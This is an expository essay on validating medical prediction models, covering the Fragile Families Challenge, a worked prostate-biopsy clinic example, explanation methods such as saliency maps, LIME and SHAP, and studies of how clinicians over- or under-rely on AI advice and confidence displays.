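A broad conclusion usually depends on several smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. The score has to hold for new cases from the same source, then for other data and settings, and then for the real task the test is supposed to represent. A decision also requires a rule for acting on the score that reflects the benefits and harms, is fair to different groups and has no bad side effects on the wider system. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the argument to a bridge that no one can cross if one span fails. Researchers should therefore spend most of their effort on the weakest condition.

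They apply the method to the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 competition in which 160 teams predicted six outcomes for American teenagers at age 15. The teams used data from researchers who had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. These low scores might suggest that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

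The first condition was well supported, because the organisers tested the models on data the teams had never seen. The others were less certain. A different study reported a score of 0.53 on the same scale for predicting the hourly wages of people in their forties, so some outcomes are easier to predict than others. The survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, and larger samples might have produced better models. Researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families to find out why some predictions had failed. One girl had better grades than predicted because people outside her immediate family gave her strong support, which the survey had not recorded.

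Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore reject the conclusion that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable. They accept the narrower conclusion that models can predict many outcomes better than chance but are likely to perform poorly with the data normally available, particularly for young people from marginalised groups.

Governments that wrongly believed life outcomes were unpredictable might give up on tools that could make their policies more effective and consistent, while those that wrongly believed outcomes were predictable might spend public money on software that fails the people it is meant to help. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite Rudner and Douglas and accept that weighing these risks involves value judgments. They judge that the results are a good reason for caution about such software. That seems sensible, although they outline the possible harms without estimating them.

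### What the biopsy clinic may claim

Suppose the clinic has tested the model on 1,000 past patients and run the stress tests. It would like to conclude that its doctors can use the model to decide which men to offer a biopsy.

| Inference | Condition | Evidence | Limit on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The results hold for similar men | The developers did not train the model on the test patients, and there are enough of them | 1,000 separate patients, 200 with cancer | None |
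| They hold for all the clinic's men | The model works with other radiologists and for men not selected using MRI | Lower MRI scores led to 25 more missed cancers, and nobody has tested the model on unselected men | Only men selected in the same way, with scans read by radiologists whose scoring the clinic has checked |
| A low predicted risk means a low risk of cancer | The records identify the men who had cancer | Some men never had a biopsy, and the clinic is still tracing them | No claim yet that a man below the threshold can safely go home |
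| The clinic should act on the risk | The threshold reflects the harms, is fair to each group and has no bad side effects | The hospital has agreed on 10%, but one ethnic group had only 80 men below the threshold | No claim yet for that group |

Once the model is in use, radiologists may begin to score doubtful scans differently if they know that a score of 3 will lead to a biopsy and a score of 2 will not. Their scores would then carry different information from the scores the model was trained on, so the clinic should compare its radiologists' scores before and after launch.

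The condition about the records is the weakest. The clinic can now make only a much narrower claim than it wanted. For men selected using MRI, with complete data and scans read by a radiologist whose scoring the clinic has checked, the model can identify some who should have a biopsy but whose doctors would not otherwise have offered one. The clinic cannot yet claim that the model is a good enough reason to cancel a biopsy.

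Under the narrower claim, the model can only add biopsies, so the clinic can't use it to spare healthy men unnecessary ones. Compared with offering everyone a biopsy, the model would have spared 385 healthy men per 1,000. If the clinic already offers every man a biopsy, the model will change nothing. The clinic should therefore decide now what evidence would justify a broader claim. For example, if it traced 400 men below the threshold and found that 15 had cancer, the upper end of the 95% interval for the cancer rate would be about 6%, well below the 10% threshold. The clinic could then reasonably start using the model to spare similar men a biopsy.

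## Deciding how much explanation a model needs and whether to trust it

Stress tests can reveal when a model fails, but usually not why. A simple formula like the Radtke calculator needs no separate explanation, because anyone can see how much each predictor adds to the risk. A neural network that takes the MRI scan itself as input is opaque. Its developers could inspect its millions of weights and still not know why it gave one man a risk of 8%. Other programs can generate an explanation of his result, but it may be wrong, and people may act on it.

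### The external and internal problems

The philosopher Emily Sullivan applies the principle of inductive risk to explanations, because accepting that a model explains something about the world means accepting a claim that could be false. Sullivan adopts the view that a model explains something if it captures what would have made a difference, for instance that a mole would not have been a melanoma if certain visual patterns had been absent.

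Sullivan compares the melanoma network with one that Wang and Kosinski built in 2018 to detect sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Both teams trained a deep neural network on labelled photographs, so the two networks are about equally opaque. Wang and Kosinski offered their results as support for a theory that hormones influence sexual orientation.

The external problem is to find independent evidence connecting what a model has learned to the phenomenon itself. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. Doctors already judge moles by their appearance, and medical research supports this, but the link between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan demands stronger outside evidence for the face network than for the melanoma network because people have used similar claims about faces to justify racism and eugenics, and because gay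 people face discrimination worldwide.

Sullivan is concerned with the harm of a wrong explanation, not the harm of a wrong diagnosis, such as a missed melanoma, which can kill. A mistaken account of what melanomas look like would do limited damage, because dermatologists could check it against what they already know.

The internal problem is to show that an explanation extracted from a model is faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reaches its output. When the stakes are higher, this needs stronger proof too, even if the more reliable method takes more resources. Researchers examined the face network with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, and found that it depended heavily on makeup and hairstyle. The network had largely learned how people groom themselves, so its results are poor evidence for a theory about facial shape and hormones.

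An explanation can be faithful to a model and still mislead people about patients. *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) describes an attempt to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that a hospital could let the others recover at home. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a rule-based model built from the same data contained the rule that patients with asthma had a very low risk of death. This was true in the records because hospitals put these patients straight into intensive care. Sending them home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive. The researchers inferred that the network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not use it. If they were right, a list of the network's reasons that included "has asthma" would have been faithful to the network, but dangerous if clinicians had taken it as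 evidence that patients with asthma could safely go home.

Sullivan's argument is about explanation and understanding, and does not claim that hospitals must understand every model they use. In a clinic, though, it is easy to go from using a model to explaining a patient's risk with it. A doctor who tells a man "your risk is low because your prostate is large" is making a claim about him as well as about the formula.

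### How programs produce explanations

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much the model's output would change if that pixel changed slightly. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the map shows where in the image the model is sensitive but not what it has detected there. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) explains that clinicians are likely to assume the model used whatever they would have looked for in the same place.

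A saliency map can also highlight the right area even when the prediction is wrong. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026), an AI gave one woman with cancer a probability of only 0.087, yet the map highlighted an area that overlapped the tumour. Anyone who saw only the map might have thought the AI had detected the tumour. A surgeon quoted in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* (2026) complained that "you know it is looking there but not whether it’s confident about its predictions".

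Feature attributions show how much each predictor contributed to a prediction. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, explains how a popular method, LIME, does this. For a man in the biopsy clinic, LIME would create many altered copies of his data, with a slightly higher PSA or a smaller prostate, for example, and run the model on each. It would then fit a simple linear formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to his real data. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They apply only to patients similar to him, so a predictor may appear unimportant because small changes to it don't affect the prediction, even though a large change would.

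SHAP, another common method, divides the credit using a rule from game theory. Fleisher notes that LIME and SHAP can disagree about which features mattered most for the same prediction. Every attribution depends on a comparison, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. The 65-year-old man, for example, has a PSA of 7 and an MRI score of 4. Compared with a man whose PSA is 1 and whose MRI score is 3, his PSA adds 1.07 to the log-odds in the Radtke formula and his scan adds 0.64. Compared with a man whose PSA is 4 and whose MRI score is 1, his PSA adds 0.31 and his scan adds 1.84. Both calculations are exact, but PSA contributes more in the first and the scan contributes more in the second. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret unless the software also shows the comparison.

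A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the result. A program finds one by changing the patient's data until the prediction crosses the threshold. The same man has a risk of 41%. At a threshold of 20%, he would not have been offered a biopsy if his MRI score had been 2, or if his PSA had been 1, or if his prostate had measured 100 ml instead of 45. Software that displayed only one of these would give a very partial picture. Sullivan also warns that the method can produce explanations that contradict each other. Counterfactual explanations describe the formula rather than the disease, so if the man's prostate grew, his calculated risk would fall but any cancer already there would remain.

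Language models can write fluent reasons for an answer, but a clinician shouldn't assume that these describe how the model reached it, because the model generates the reasons as text too. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) includes such rationales among the methods that tend to make a system appear more interpretable than it is.

### Checks for faithfulness

Developers can test an attribution by using it to predict how the model will respond to altered patients that the explanation program has not used, then running the model on them. It is better to compare the predicted risks, particularly near the threshold, than to count how often the explanation and the model put a patient on the same side of it. If the model puts 95 of 100 altered patients below the threshold, an explanation that puts everyone below it will agree with the model 95% of the time.

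Developers can test a saliency map by covering the highlighted area and checking whether the model's output changes more than when they cover another area of the same size. They can also replace the model's trained weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the model learned. Nicolson and colleagues cite research finding that many saliency methods produce explanations that do not depend on the underlying model.

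A harder test is to plant a fault in the model. Developers could add a small mark to the corner of every cancer scan, train a copy of the model on these images, confirm that it relies on the mark, and check whether the explanation reveals this. Nicolson and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations are often poor at exposing such false clues.

An explanation can agree with doctors without being faithful to how the model made its prediction. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) compared heat maps with tumours that radiologists had outlined, and found an average overlap of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that the maps often marked the right place. But a program that always highlighted the most tumour-like spot in a lung would also score well, regardless of what the model had used to make its prediction.

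### Interpretable models, proven reliability and useful approximations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An interpretable model is simple enough for people to follow, like a short list of rules or a weighted sum. Rudin thinks explanations added afterwards must misrepresent the model to some degree, and that interpretable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. The pneumonia case supports this view, because the researchers found the asthma problem by reading the rules.

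Rudin's position is strongest where a direct comparison finds little or no difference in performance, which is plausible for models with few predictors. It is weaker for images, where Fleisher reports that many developers see a clear gain in accuracy from neural networks, because a less accurate model also harms patients. A model that is easy to read can still have link uncertainty. The Radtke formula would be just as easy to read if its developers had wrongly counted men without a biopsy as free of cancer.

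Others think that proven reliability can be enough to justify trusting a model. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and that careful testing for accuracy should take priority over explanation. Writing about computer simulations in 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek similarly argued that people can have good grounds to trust a process that reliably gives correct results, even if nobody can follow all its steps.

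The comparison with drugs is good up to a point, but a model that is reliable in one hospital may fail in another, whereas a pill contains the same substance everywhere. Developers also have to test a model for the decision it will inform. The pneumonia network reliably predicted deaths among patients who received hospital care, but the hospital wanted to know who could safely do without it. The best evidence for this position would be randomised trials at several hospitals in which patients did better when their doctors used an opaque model.

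Holm objects that validation is not always enough when doctor and patient decide together. Suppose an opaque program recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. She will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and being told that the program is usually right seems a poor answer. Holm is surely right that she is owed an explanation, but much of it is evidence about the treatments, which the doctor can get from clinical trials. A list of the program's most influential inputs might not help her. If the doctor can find no outside support for such a drastic operation, that is a reason not to recommend it yet.

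Fleisher defends approximate explanations against the charge that they are mere rationalisations. Critics object that a method like LIME calculates something quite different from the original model and that its results don't always match the model's. Fleisher accepts both points but replies that the same is true of respectable science. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules don't interact, yet it helps people understand why pressure rises with temperature. A deliberate simplification can direct attention to the factors that matter by leaving out the rest.

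This answers the claim that such explanations could never provide understanding, but, as Fleisher acknowledges, it doesn't show that any particular one does. Scientists know roughly when the gas law stops working, while a clinician looking at a LIME chart usually doesn't know when the explanation does. An explanation would be comparable to the gas law if it correctly predicted how the model responds to new changes, and if developers had measured the range over which it holds.

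Rudin's advice is the sensible default for the biopsy clinic, with its five predictors. A supplier who wants to sell the clinic an opaque model should have to show a worthwhile gain in net benefit over a readable formula. For a network that reads scans, the clinic has to rely mainly on evidence of reliability, and explanations are most useful to the people looking for faults before launch. In Fleisher's example from outside medicine, LIME revealed that a program was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

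### Whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model

Regulators have called for explanations partly in the hope that they will help clinicians notice a model's mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians. Each participant read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They did two cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers deliberately biased the model in three of the six. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations.

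Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. But even at the top of that interval, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

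*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. In one example, the model's heat map highlighted bones outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The heat map had revealed the fault, so the main problem was not an unfaithful explanation. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of the participants did not know that models could be systematically biased, which suggests that training might help. The researchers who studied the face network had an easier task, because they had no patient waiting for a diagnosis and could look for a pattern across many images.

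Later studies have had mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025), a review, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two.

Nicolson and colleagues asked ten British clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with a model's estimates, and 14.3 days when the software also displayed similar images from the training data. The improvement from adding those images could easily be due to chance. Some participants did worse with the explanations than without them, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. The clinicians relied on the model appropriately, following it when it was closer than they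 were and ignoring it when it was not, in 66% of cases without explanations and 69% with them. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better by copying it.

Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, gave 22 doctors difficult lung cases and four styles of explanation: a decision tree, a flowchart, a table and highlighted text. Highlighted text earned the most trust, but the style had no significant effect on accuracy. The experiment had no group without explanations. The doctors were also right at least 95% of the time, even when the AI was less reliable, so there was little room for any style to improve their accuracy.

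Several more favourable studies could not have detected the problem that Jabbour and colleagues found. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) included only correct advice, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their accuracy. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control a patient's lung cancer. Their sensitivity rose from 0.72 to 0.87, but they received the model's predictions and SHAP explanations together, so nobody can tell how much the explanations contributed. The lung scan study that measured overlap with tumours reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps, but they were reading the same scans for the second time.

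The most relevant summary, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), reviews 51 studies. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found that they made clinicians more likely to accept it, one found no effect and one had mixed results. These six studies were small, but a much larger experiment outside the review's main analysis also suggests that explanations do not reliably prevent this error. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions.

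The two successful designs made clinicians compare possibilities. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other presented similar past cases. Their studies included only 10 and 16 clinicians, so the designs are promising but not established. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

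Higher trust is therefore a poor measure of success. Sullivan observes that an explanation designed to persuade people doesn't have to be faithful, citing Amazon's reasons for recommending products. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the risk that a convincing explanation of wrong advice will create unwarranted trust.

Overall accuracy can also hide this harm. In an invented example, the biopsy clinic's model advises sending 1,000 men home, 50 of whom have cancer.

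| | Healthy men sent home | Men with cancer sent home | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 760 | 25 | 785 |
| Advice and explanation | 798 | 35 | 813 |

The explanation makes clinicians follow the advice more often, which spares 38 healthy men a biopsy and causes ten more missed cancers. Accuracy rises by nearly three percentage points. But if a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the ten extra missed cancers do as much harm as 90 unnecessary biopsies. That outweighs the 38 biopsies avoided, so the clinic would do better without the explanation. Trials should report results for right and wrong advice separately.

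### Matching the explanation to the harm

The clinic can decide what it needs by working through five steps:

1. Write down who will use the explanation, what they may do because of it, and who is harmed if it is wrong.
2. Look for evidence outside the model that the pattern is true of patients and still holds under the planned decision.
3. Test whether the explanation is faithful, with a pass mark fixed beforehand.
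4. If clinicians will see it, compare them with a group that gets the prediction alone, and include wrong predictions.
5. If it fails, remove it, then either use an interpretable model or restrict what people may do with the opaque one.

The fourth step can include false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used them in ten cases, shuffling the contributions of different features and having experts check that the results were not medically plausible, without telling clinicians that these explanations were false. If clinicians found such explanations as convincing as the real ones, the real ones would probably be reassuring them rather than informing them.

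The table applies the steps to four possible uses of a network that reads MRI scans.

| Use | Harm if the explanation is wrong | Explanation needed | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers look for faults before launch | Small, if they confirm each suspicion | Saliency maps for many scans, from more than one method | Change the suspected feature and rerun the model |
| A doctor considers an extra biopsy | An unnecessary biopsy | The area of the scan that raised the risk | Cover the area, and randomise the weights |
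| A doctor considers cancelling a biopsy | A missed cancer | What lowered the risk, and what would have raised it | The same checks, a planted fault, and a trial with wrong advice |
| Researchers claim to have found a new sign of cancer | Wrong decisions in many hospitals | A specific pattern that holds across patients | All the faithfulness checks, and independent studies of the sign itself |

*AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* (2026) cites a systematic review which concluded that an opaque but accurate model is acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a full justification. That is reasonable if "low-risk" describes the harm an error would cause, not how routine the task is. Sending a man home from screening is routine, but doing so wrongly can be the most harmful mistake the clinic makes.

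The clinic could therefore let its developers use saliency maps straight away, and show them to doctors considering an extra biopsy once the maps pass the two checks in the table. It should not show them as a reason to cancel a biopsy until a trial has found that doctors still catch the model's mistakes, and even then it would need the results from the cancer registry.

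## What clinicians do when a model states its confidence

Doctors who can't rely on a heat map might still be able to use the model's confidence. In the biopsy clinic, a displayed risk of 3% means 97% confidence that the man has no cancer. A doctor could accept that prediction quickly and spend more time on a man whose risk is close to the 10% threshold.

The aim is for clinicians to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and the tendency to do so is automation bias. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. A display that only makes clinicians trust the model more will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

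A predicted risk is harder to mark as right or wrong than a yes-or-no answer, since some men with a predicted cancer risk of 8% will have cancer. Researchers usually avoid this problem by giving clinicians definite advice, such as "biopsy" or "no biopsy", on cases where the researchers know the answer. They can then easily count how often clinicians rely on the advice, but they also mark doctors down for following sensible advice that happened to turn out badly.

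### Counting the two errors separately

To measure reliance, researchers can ask doctors to make a decision, show them the model's advice and then ask for a final decision. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini use this sequence in *Calibrating Reliance*. The table applies it to an invented test in which the clinic's doctors read 200 past cases with known biopsy results.

| Doctor's first decision | Model's advice | Cases | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
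|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In 30 cases the doctors were initially right and the model was wrong. They abandoned their right decision in nine of these, so the over-reliance rate is 30%. In another 40 cases the doctors were initially wrong and the model was right. They kept their wrong decision in 24 of these, so the under-reliance rate is 60%. Their accuracy rose from 70% to 73.5%. It would have been 90% if they had always known when to follow the model.

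Suppose the clinic adds a confidence display and the doctors follow the model more often. They now abandon a right decision in 15 of the 30 cases and keep a wrong one in only 18 of the 40. Accuracy is still 73.5%, because there are six more errors of one type and six fewer of the other. If the extra errors are missed cancers and the avoided ones are unnecessary biopsies, the display has done harm, because a missed cancer counts as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

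Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is worse depends on what the model is used for. The clinic currently uses its model only to suggest additional biopsies, so a doctor who follows wrong advice does an unnecessary biopsy, and one who rejects right advice misses a cancer. Under-reliance is therefore more harmful for now. If the clinic later uses the model to cancel biopsies, missed cancers will come from over-reliance instead.

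Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini also combine the results into a single "appropriate reliance" score, which is harder to interpret. It counts cases in which the model is wrong but the doctor ends up right, and cases in which the doctor switches to the model's right answer. When the doctor and model agree from the start, the case counts only if the doctor becomes more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. The score is therefore low when doctors and the model seldom disagree. If their confidence never changed, the doctors in the table would score 18.5%, which the paper's scale classes as "insufficient". Perfect decisions would raise that only to 35%, or "fair".

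### Experiments that disagree about the commoner error

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six studies with more than 300 medical professionals, who read scans, heart tracings and endoscopy videos with help from a simulated AI that was about 80% accurate. The average appropriate reliance score was 0.28. The AI contradicted the professionals' first opinion in only 27% of cases, so the score doesn't mean that they relied on it wrongly in the other 72%.

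Participants kept their first decision 72% of the time when they disagreed with the model. When the advice was right, the odds of keeping a wrong decision were about twice the odds of correcting it. When the advice was wrong, the odds of abandoning a right decision were less than 37% of the odds of keeping it. The main problem was therefore that participants relied on the advice too little, and accuracy rose only slightly (the paper gives both 2 and 3.5 percentage points).

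Dermatologists were even more reluctant to change their minds in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). Their under-reliance rate was therefore 90% and their over-reliance rate 14%.

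In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice had a serious effect. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other 22 got versions in which the researchers had inserted deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

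Physicians scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if the whole gap arose in those cases, accuracy in them was about 29 points lower.

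ChatGPT-4o's age matters little because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A bigger limitation is that the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from help that the group given the errors didn't get, and the trial can't separate this from automation bias. The trial does show that a 20-hour course didn't fully protect physicians from a chatbot's mistakes.

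Other studies found that clinicians did worse when the advice was wrong. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested it and 40.0% when the aid was wrong. DHInsights describes a study from July 2026 in which an AI wrongly predicted which patients with an invented disease would respond well to a treatment. Doctors kept trusting the AI even when the patients' results contradicted it.

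The timing of the advice may explain some of the disagreement. The dermatologists saw the advice after giving an answer, and people are often reluctant to abandon one. The physicians in Pakistan could consult ChatGPT while working out the diagnosis, and the autism aid also gave its advice before clinicians decided. This is only a plausible guess, because the studies also differed in the task, the AI and the clinicians' experience.

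### Poor advice that physicians improved

A large experiment on sepsis treatment doesn't fit a simple account of automation bias. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult written cases. For each case, the physicians chose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

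The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three forms of advice and withheld the advice in one case, to see how physicians did on their own.

| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
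| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommended treatment made far better decisions than they would have by copying it, and significantly better decisions than those who saw options to avoid. But no form of advice led to significantly better decisions than having none, so the apparent gain of nine points from a single recommendation could be due to chance.

Physicians also over-relied on the AI. Those who saw its recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 27% of cases, whereas unaided physicians chose it in 8%, and the increase was about the same for good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, many chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these choices were optimal much more often than those further from it. Sivaraman and colleagues think a weak recommendation made physicians look at the case again. A few physicians' comments support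 this, including one from a participant who felt that someone was watching over their decision.

A poor treatment recommendation is easier to improve on than a wrong diagnosis, because a slightly different dose may be fine, while a diagnosis close to the right one may still lead to the wrong treatment. That may be why these physicians coped better than those in Pakistan.

A list of two or three treatments to consider is also a way of expressing uncertainty, much like a conformal set. The list didn't help these physicians, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Showing doctors more of the software's uncertainty doesn't necessarily improve their decisions.

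### Five ways to communicate performance

In *Beyond Confidence Scores*, Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) advise designers of medical software to show how well a model has done on similar past cases. They cite an experiment with 272 people and five conditions. People made better decisions when told the AI's accuracy on similar cases, but not when told its overall accuracy.

The original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), describes a study of American adults from Prolific, an online panel, who were not recruited as clinicians. They had to say whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, a task the researchers chose partly because it needs no expert knowledge. Each participant made ten practice decisions and then 40 that counted towards a bonus. The AI was right in 32 of the 40.

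The table gives the average score for each condition. The last three columns show the odds that participants followed the AI, relative to those who saw only its prediction.

| What participants saw | Average score | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice with low confidence | Odds of following wrong advice with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
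| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Overall accuracy is the same figure for every case, so it can't help anyone decide which predictions to doubt. The other two displays vary from case to case, and people who saw them followed correct advice more often and were more likely to reject wrong advice that came with a low figure.

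The 2026 article's abstract omits that ordinary confidence scores did at least as well as accuracy on similar cases. It also describes showing accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. In the original data, however, this display made people more likely to follow confident but wrong advice than seeing the prediction alone did. Confidence scores produced a larger increase, but the difference between the two displays was not statistically significant.

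There are other reasons for caution. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately rather than by random assignment. An overall test of score differences among the five groups fell just short of statistical significance before adjustment for age and practice scores. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could judge how reliable the displayed figures were. Doctors at the biopsy clinic seldom learn whether they were right about the men they send home.

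An earlier experiment, in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), found a similarly modest benefit when people made predictions about subjects such as income and credit. An AI's prediction improved their accuracy considerably, and adding information about its uncertainty improved it slightly more (p = 0.049).

### Confidence displays for clinicians

Studies of confidence displays have often measured outcomes such as clinicians' trust and speed rather than the quality of their decisions. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* tested software that outlines diseased tissue on MRI scans of the spine. Nine physicians made 270 evaluations, some with the software's uncertainty displayed and some without. With the display, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and the time they took fell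 from 45 to 39 seconds. Among junior doctors, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7.

These results would be good news if the physicians spent the saved time on the doubtful parts of the outline, but bad news if the display reassured them and they checked less. Ratings of trust and average speed can't show which happened. That would require counting how many wrong outlines the physicians corrected in each condition.

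*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that clinicians overruled an AI in 88% of cases at first and in 33% after a system for scoring its confidence was introduced. When the stated confidence was between 90% and 99%, they overruled it 1.7% of the time. The paper presents this as evidence that calibrated confidence increases trust.

The lower override rate alone isn't evidence that the clinicians made better decisions. If those high-confidence predictions were well calibrated, between 1% and 10% of them were wrong. An average error rate of 5% would mean 50 errors per 1,000 predictions, and clinicians who overruled only 17 predictions would miss at least 33 of those errors. Fewer overrides could still be an improvement if most of the earlier ones had been mistaken.

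Clinicians' own confidence is no better a measure of success. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reread them with AI. They changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, but changed their classification of the image in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from taking a second look. In the autism study, too, clinicians' confidence did not match whether the aid was right.

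### Why confident wrong answers are the hardest to catch

A confidence display directs clinicians' attention to low-confidence predictions and away from errors made with high confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured this with 184 adults from the general population. The participants solved 20 logic puzzles alone and then saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. Each piece of advice was labeled high, medium or low confidence.

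In eight puzzles, the confidence label was helpful because right advice was labelled high-confidence or wrong advice was labelled low-confidence. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. In seven puzzles the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. An index of automation bias was 0.14 when wrong advice was labelled low-confidence and 0.46 when it was labelled high-confidence. Participants also tended to reject right advice that was labelled low-confidence.

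Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the labels strongly affected what people did.

Even a perfectly calibrated model will sometimes be confident and wrong, although Fregosi and colleagues call high confidence in a wrong answer "miscalibrated". If 100 men in the biopsy clinic have a displayed risk of 2%, we would expect two to have cancer. The display can't distinguish those two from the other 98, and a doctor who uses it properly will send all 100 home. Identifying the men who need a biopsy would require information that the model doesn't have.

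High confidence also makes it harder for information outside the model to change the decision. Suppose a doctor notices something the model doesn't take into account, and it multiplies a man's odds of cancer by five. If the model showed a risk of 8%, his risk is now about 30% and he should have a biopsy. If it showed 2%, his risk is now about 9%, which is still below the clinic's biopsy threshold.

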